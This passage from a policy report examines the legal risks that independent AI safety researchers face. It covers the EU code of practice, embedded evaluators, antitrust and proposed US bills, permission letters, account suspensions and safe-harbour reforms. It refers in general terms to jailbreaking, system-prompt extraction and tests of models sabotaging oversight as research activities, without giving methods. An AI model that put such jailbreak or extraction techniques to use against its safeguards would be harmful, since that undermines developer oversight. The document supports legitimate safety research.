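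A prosecutor can still bring charges if a company has promised not to sue. A statement from the company that the research is authorised protects researchers more, because the prosecution would then struggle to prove unauthorised access. The permission would not excuse a different crime, such as possessing illegal images that the model generated.

### External evaluators under the EU code of practice

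The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

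Signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has already shown the model is comparably safe, or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

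In return, evaluators should get much more access than an API customer does. Adequate access can include the model's internal activity while it answers, its scores for possible next words, its written reasoning, and gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the output. It can also include the version with the fewest safeguards, which lets evaluators measure the model's capabilities without spending weeks on jailbreaks.

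The code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. It includes a promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. Closing their accounts would be technical retaliation. To keep this protection, evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
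- deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten the developer or others.

Evaluators must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The developer can take longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing would materially increase the risk. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' prompts or the resulting answers without the evaluators' express permission.

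This is the strongest of the published promises, but it does not cover everyone who tests a model. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and a direct competitor would have trouble presenting itself as independent. Signing the code also does not create a contract between the developer and an evaluator. If the developer broke its promise, the evaluator could complain to the European Commission, but it would be safer with the same promise in its own agreement with the developer.

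### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the plan would give organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would see the company's internal systems, training and safety practices, check that it follows its own procedures, and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

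Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators by the end of September. It also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

An evaluator embedded in a company can examine a model before release, which no outside customer can do. But it depends on the company for workspace and data, and may hesitate to publish findings that would make it lose them. Its contract therefore needs to specify what it may publish and on what grounds the company may end its access. A rival's own staff are poorly suited to this role because they would learn trade secrets and unreleased plans. Even an independent evaluator working inside two competing laboratories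 has to avoid sharing one company's plans with the other, because doing so could create antitrust problems for both.

### When antitrust law affects joint testing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or simply restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

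Testing a rival's released model and publishing the results carries little antitrust risk, since customers learn more and each company stays free to compete. Privately sharing details of a flaw so that both companies can fix it should usually be defensible too. The risk grows if the companies also exchange prices, costs or launch plans, or agree to hide each other's bad results from customers for longer than it takes to fix the problem.

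An agreement that neither company will release a model until it passes a joint test is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own schedule. The joint investment is much easier to defend. EU competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, so two companies that operate in Europe need advice on both systems.

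Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason rivals do not work together more on safety. Company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies directly. In late 2024, US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work, testified that its members have discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it.

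The paper recommends a bill that its authors helped to develop, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem. They also concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries contribute to it, and that current law presumably permits some sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption. Antitrust law therefore explains the lack of joint decisions about releases better than it explains the lack of joint tests.

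### What Senator Schiff's bill would permit

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let two or more companies or other non-federal bodies exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks without violating antitrust law. Assistance includes software, data and staff, and permitted purposes include testing and evaluation. Two laboratories could therefore lend each other researchers to check whether their models help people make biological weapons. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill, S. 5105, on 23 July 2026, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same day.

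The bill covers serious dangers such as theft or misuse by hostile states, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement and certain kinds of unauthorised access. It would probably protect the 2025 exchange's tests on biological weapons and on sabotaging oversight. Tests for flattery or invented facts would mostly fall outside it. That does not make them illegal, but the companies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

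A company using the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of its conduct serving another aim. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. For example, a team that learned how a rival blocks questions about weapons could use that information to strengthen its own safeguards, but the company could lose its defence if the information went to its product team to make its chatbot more popular.

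The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model, including its training and testing, to reduce one of these risks. They would first have to give the Justice Department's antitrust chief written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The exemption for sharing information would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a good-faith arrangement that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

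The bill would displace only antitrust law, so it would not give anyone a right to test a rival's model. A company that shared findings from a test the rival had prohibited could still face a contract claim.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the bill's supporters. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' requests for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that the administration called their effort "moat-digging",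 meaning an attempt to shut out competitors.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted the exemption. Like the distillation bills, it will lapse on 3 January unless it passes first. Schiff's party will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but a new bill would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

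### What a written permission should settle

A short letter can be enough if it covers the points the parties are likely to disagree on later. It should name the organisations and the model versions, and state that it overrides the ordinary terms where they conflict. If a cloud company hosts the model, the researcher needs that company's consent too.

- Acts allowed. The letter should list jailbreaking, fine-tuning, extracting system prompts and estimating hidden parameters separately if the study needs them. It should say that the owner authorises these acts, not only that it will not sue, because authorisation also helps against a criminal charge.
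- Accounts. It should identify the accounts and say whether the team may pose as ordinary customers. The owner should tell its abuse team, or an automated system may ban the accounts on the first day.
- Query limits. It should set a maximum number of queries, a rate and an end date. If the plan is for 50,000 prompts, "reasonable use" is too vague.
- Use of outputs for training. It should say whether the team may train a research model, a safety filter or a commercial product on the answers.
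- Data retention. It should say how long the team keeps transcripts and tuned weights, and who else may see them. A team that deletes everything at once cannot answer a challenge to its results. The letter should also say whether the owner may train on the team's prompts, because a model that has learned the test will look safer than it is.
- Disclosure period. It should give the owner a fixed time to repair a flaw, such as 30 business days, and let the team publish afterwards even if the flaw remains. Otherwise, an owner could block the paper by never finishing the repair.
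- Publication. The owner can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and to remove details that would help an attacker. It should not have a veto over failure rates or conclusions.

The letter also needs to cover what happens if the owner withdraws permission. The owner will usually insist on being able to stop further testing at any time. The researcher should insist that completed tests remain authorised and that their results can still be published.

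## Effects on independent safety research and proposals for reform

Most researchers do not have written permission from a model's owner. They can test a closed model anyway or choose a less risky subject, and many say the law makes them choose the safer option. There is good evidence that AI companies close researchers' accounts, but much less evidence that they sue them.

### The 2024 review of seven developers

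The main study is the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 who work on AI, security and law. They compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main system, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, they checked whether outsiders could see more than the final answer, whether the company promised not to sue researchers, and how it handled suspended accounts.

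None of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 brief on the same study. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue over some security research, but each reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and the team found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

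Cohere and OpenAI went further than the other companies. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, which suggests that public criticism can change a policy quickly. The researchers still found the scope of OpenAI's promise unclear.

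The comparison of policies is reliable because anyone could check the documents, but it describes early 2024. HackerOne's framework and the EU code of practice have since added promises that some researchers can use. However, Davidson and colleagues found in late 2025 that the prohibitions were still in place. The larger 2026 audit by Newman and Sawicki didn't cover bans on testing.

The paper's account of how these policies affect researchers is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, a sample they call imperfect because it leaves out people who decided against safety research or lacked access to the models. That omission probably makes the study understate how much the policies deter research. But the authors were campaigning for a safe harbour, so they had reason to notice cases that supported one.

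### Stated fear, closed accounts and lawsuits

In March 2024, members of the same group published an open letter asking AI companies for legal and technical protection. They announced it in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. The signatories wrote that fear of legal risks held back independent researchers' work.

The letter is good evidence that many people in the field were worried. It doesn't show how many had dropped or changed a study, and signing a letter takes little effort. The paper, the letter, the Stanford brief, a proposal to Congress and much of the evidence sent to the U.S. Copyright Office also share some authors, so it is easy to count the same evidence several times.

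Account suspensions are stronger evidence because they are actions taken against researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at four companies, most of them at Midjourney. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell what led to those suspensions or whether the companies later reversed them. In the public case, Midjourney suspended an artist who had found that its model reproduced copyrighted images. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and the company may also block their credit card and email address.

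There is little direct evidence that these restrictions have changed studies. The best example is the paper mentioned earlier, whose authors wrote that they kept one experiment small because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. This shows that they feared losing their accounts, but it doesn't show that they feared a lawsuit.

Threats fall between suspensions and lawsuits. In their memorandum to the Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers described how a model's owner banned a researcher and changed its terms to warn infringers that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning was aimed at people who knowingly infringe copyright at the company's expense, so a researcher who documents copying by the model has a good argument that it doesn't apply to them.

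The weakest evidence is for lawsuits against safety researchers. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking while trying to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. This shows that a developer is willing to call unwelcome testing hacking, but the newspaper had already sued OpenAI. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued over a breach of its terms.

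AI safety researchers have reason to worry because social media companies have acted against people who studied their platforms. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit the following year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. An AI company could bring a similar suit, and a small organisation would need lawyers to defend itself even if it eventually won.

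On this evidence, losing an account is a more immediate problem for researchers than being sued. A company's promise not to sue would not, by itself, prevent most of the documented harm.

### Who bears the risk

A rival company's safety team has lawyers, and perhaps a contact at the model's owner who can restore a suspended account. But it is also the most likely target of a serious legal claim, because competition clauses apply to it directly and it can pay damages. Its lawyers may stop a study that a doctoral student would have run.

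University lawyers are there to protect the university rather than the researcher. Researchers may also need their account with the AI company for unrelated work, so a suspension over one jailbreak study can delay several projects. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers begin only after seeing others do similar work, and keep to the same limits. One well-known suspension could therefore discourage many researchers the company never contacts.

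Non-profit evaluators often depend on developers for early access or contracts. They may worry less about a lawsuit than about not being invited to test the next model, which no court would treat as a legal wrong. Individuals have the least protection because they usually have no lawyer and OpenAI's consumer terms don't limit the damages they could owe.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that, although academics publish plenty of jailbreak studies, much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they test, and thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. They don't give figures for either group, but their argument is consistent with the earlier paper's complaint that knowing somebody at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its access programmes, while others never received a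 reply.

### What researchers study instead

Longpre and colleagues found from their own experience and discussions that most independent red teaming focused on Llama 2 and OpenAI's models. Researchers could attack Llama 2 on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. They chose OpenAI's models because these were capable, widely used and available through an API, and because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

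Legal risk is only one explanation for the popularity of open-weight models. Researchers also need a model's weights to study its internals, regardless of the terms of service, and they can keep using a downloaded copy after the provider retires the model. Comparing jailbreak studies before and after OpenAI's policy change in January 2024 is one way to separate these causes, and it would be more useful to policymakers than another open letter. If legal risk had been holding researchers back, studies of GPT-4 should have increased afterwards relative to studies of Claude, whose developer made no similar change at the time.

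Researchers may also keep studying a closed model but choose less risky questions. The 2024 paper describes an incentive to test harmless-looking prompts rather than dangerous ones, and to test text rather than images or the use of software tools. If this is common, the behaviour most likely to hurt someone will be the least studied in published research.

Researchers still test closed models with benchmarks such as *AM-Bench*, but less is known about how those models hold up against a determined attacker or behave after fine-tuning. Results from downloadable models are a poor guide, because the provider of a closed model may add filters, hidden instructions and monitoring. For example, a jailbreak that works on Llama 80% of the time might never get through Claude's filters, or it might work just as well.

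Developers run their own safety tests, but Stanford HAI notes that they don't release evaluations outsiders can reproduce, so the public has to trust their figures.

### The developers' case for limits

The most serious reason for restricting tests is that a malicious user can claim to be a researcher. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent looks the same whoever types it. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. Testing could still add risk, however. A hostile government may not need a safe harbour, but a less capable person might use one to keep trying, and even an honest tester who succeeds ends up with the instructions.

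One narrower rule would have researchers register a plan in advance, as Longpre and colleagues suggest. The plan would list the team, its API key, the sensitive topics and the dates. If the company's monitoring flagged the account, staff could compare the prompts with the plan. A team that registered to study self-harm would lose its protection if it began asking about explosives. A company could still limit full tests on the most dangerous subjects to vetted people.

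Developers could address the concern about copying by restricting how researchers use a model's answers instead of banning the tests. Researchers would promise to keep the answers out of training sets and let an independent person check that they had. A limit on the number of queries would work less well, because a large safety study could need as many queries as the copying campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

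Tests can also expose personal data, either because a model has memorised it or because an agent opens somebody else's records. Under the draft safe harbour in the 2024 paper, researchers must stop at once, report the problem and delete their copies. This lets them prove that a leak exists but makes it hard to measure how often leaks happen. To measure that, a team could create its own accounts, fill them with invented records and try to extract those.

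Finally, a developer may need time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. The draft would keep vulnerabilities confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Some jailbreaks have no quick repair, so without a deadline a company could suppress the result indefinitely. The team could publish the failure rate on time and withhold the exact prompts.

None of these rules removes the developer's commercial reason to dislike bad results. The draft addresses this reason directly with a promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests. A rival's safety team would benefit most from that promise but would probably find it hardest to get.

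### What each reform would do for one student

Suppose a doctoral student opens an API account in her own name, sends a closed model 3,000 jailbreak prompts about self-harm, and publishes how often they worked. The model owner's terms prohibit jailbreaking. The table shows what each of the main reforms would do for her if she met its conditions.

| Reform | Keeps her account open? | Stops a claim by the owner? | Stops a prosecution? | Binds an unwilling developer? |
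|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary legal promise | No | Yes | No, but authorisation would weaken a charge of unauthorised access | No |
| Voluntary account protection with appeals | Yes, or restores it on appeal | No | No | No |
| Statutory research defence | Only if the statute says so | Yes, for the claims it lists | Yes, for the offences it lists | Yes |
| Voiding contract terms | No | Contract claims only | No | Yes |
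| Mandatory access for accredited evaluators | No, as she isn't accredited | No | No | Yes, but only for accredited evaluators |

A voluntary legal promise is the quickest reform, since a company can publish one without waiting for Congress. The open letter's signatories and HackerOne support it. The main objection is that the companies that most need outside testing may refuse. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies like the idea but have cautious lawyers, and that several have indicated they won't change until the government compels them. OpenAI's change in 2024 shows that some will act voluntarily. But a promise gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith.

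Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension would address the harm that has actually happened. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and colleagues argue that suspensions put honest researchers at a disadvantage, because they stop investigating flaws that malicious users continue to exploit. Companies can object that they would have to examine thousands of excuses from banned users. Longpre and colleagues answer that universities and non-profits could do the vetting. Each would receive its own API keys, authorise its researchers and take responsibility for misuse. The University of Michigan already has a similar role in research on Meta's social-media data. If a company prefers to make the decisions itself, an independent reviewer could hear appeals within about 30 days.

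The paper doesn't fully resolve a weakness in this scheme, which, as sketched, checks whether the account belongs to somebody at a recognised academic or research institution. The artist whom Midjourney banned would have failed that test, although his is the best-documented case in the paper. An appeals process should look at what the person did, and treat a university affiliation as helpful but not essential.

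A statutory defence would protect the student most, because it could also shield her from prosecution. Klyman and colleagues want Congress to add one to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Section 9 of the bill already contains a safe harbour for research on social media, but it probably doesn't cover AI services. They also suggest extending a Defense Department bug bounty from security flaws to unsafe model behaviour, which would authorise tests of the models the department adopts.

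Lawmakers would have to define the research they want to protect. They could start from the wording that the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers proposed for the anti-circumvention exemption refused in 2024. It would have required researchers to use their results mainly to make the system more trustworthy. Congress would have to drop the proposal's requirement that the tester own the machine or have the operator's permission, and extend the protection to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Senator Mark Warner supported an exemption for safety research but wanted clear signs of good faith.

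Opponents can reasonably say that "good faith" is vague and that attackers will invoke it. Listing the conditions in the statute would help, as Portugal's law for security researchers does. A researcher who had to prove the defence in court would still have to pay a lawyer, so Congress could also let judges dismiss weak claims early and award costs.

A simpler reform is to void contract terms. Newman and Sawicki recommend this for certain one-sided clauses, and a legislature could do the same for clauses that forbid good-faith testing or publication. Developers would object that they need enforceable rules against abuse. To address this, the statute could keep those clauses enforceable against anyone not doing good-faith research, and could leave intact any bans on training models on outputs. The developer could still close a researcher's account unless the law also forbade retaliation.

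### Bills for appointed auditors and laws on disclosure

Mandatory access for chosen evaluators has attracted the most political support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports Representative Sam Liccardo's view that large developers and safety advocates both back third-party auditing. Developers have reason to prefer auditing to a safe harbour because they know who the auditor is and can require confidentiality.

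The leading example is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would need an annual independent audit of their compliance. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development would also have to retain a government-licensed verification organisation. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

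Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill because competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also praised the audit provisions but asked for changes, according to a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

The main objection is that a verifier may be lenient with the company that hires it. The bill would address this by licensing verifiers and requiring an annual report to Congress on their independence from the industry. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a stronger remedy, a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them neutrally.

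Other proposals would have the government evaluate models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint called for mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but would not give CAISI the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warned that CAISI would need enough staff, because the plan would let a developer release its model if the evaluation missed a deadline.

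Neither approach helps the student. Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions no protection for outsiders who test a model without being appointed to do so. The summary also defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so verifiers would not be required to examine the self-harm prompts in the student's study.

Trahan revised the bill in November. Lau and colleagues, relying on Politico, describe changes to its effect on state laws, its incident reporting and its rules for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns independent researchers, but a summary can leave out a minor provision, so anyone hoping to rely on the bill would need to check its final text.

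Two rival proposals appeared at the start of December. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model and use independent verifiers, as the revised FRONTIER Act does. Hashim et al. also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. As they describe them, all of these measures concern evaluators with an official role.

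California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes a different approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as trusting companies to disclose how they manage risks while letting government bodies verify what they say. The paper adds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. As enacted in 2025, the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It contains no defence for an outsider who breaks a developer's terms to test a model. The federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also protected whistleblowing employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

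Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three federal bills would displace stronger state laws. California could therefore add its own research defence. It could void the contract terms and exempt the student from the state's computer-crime law, but it couldn't excuse a violation of the CFAA or the DMCA. Congress could do more with a short amendment to any of the bills, copying the EU code's promise of no retaliation against evaluators. The amendment would help the student only if it covered people whom no developer or agency had appointed.
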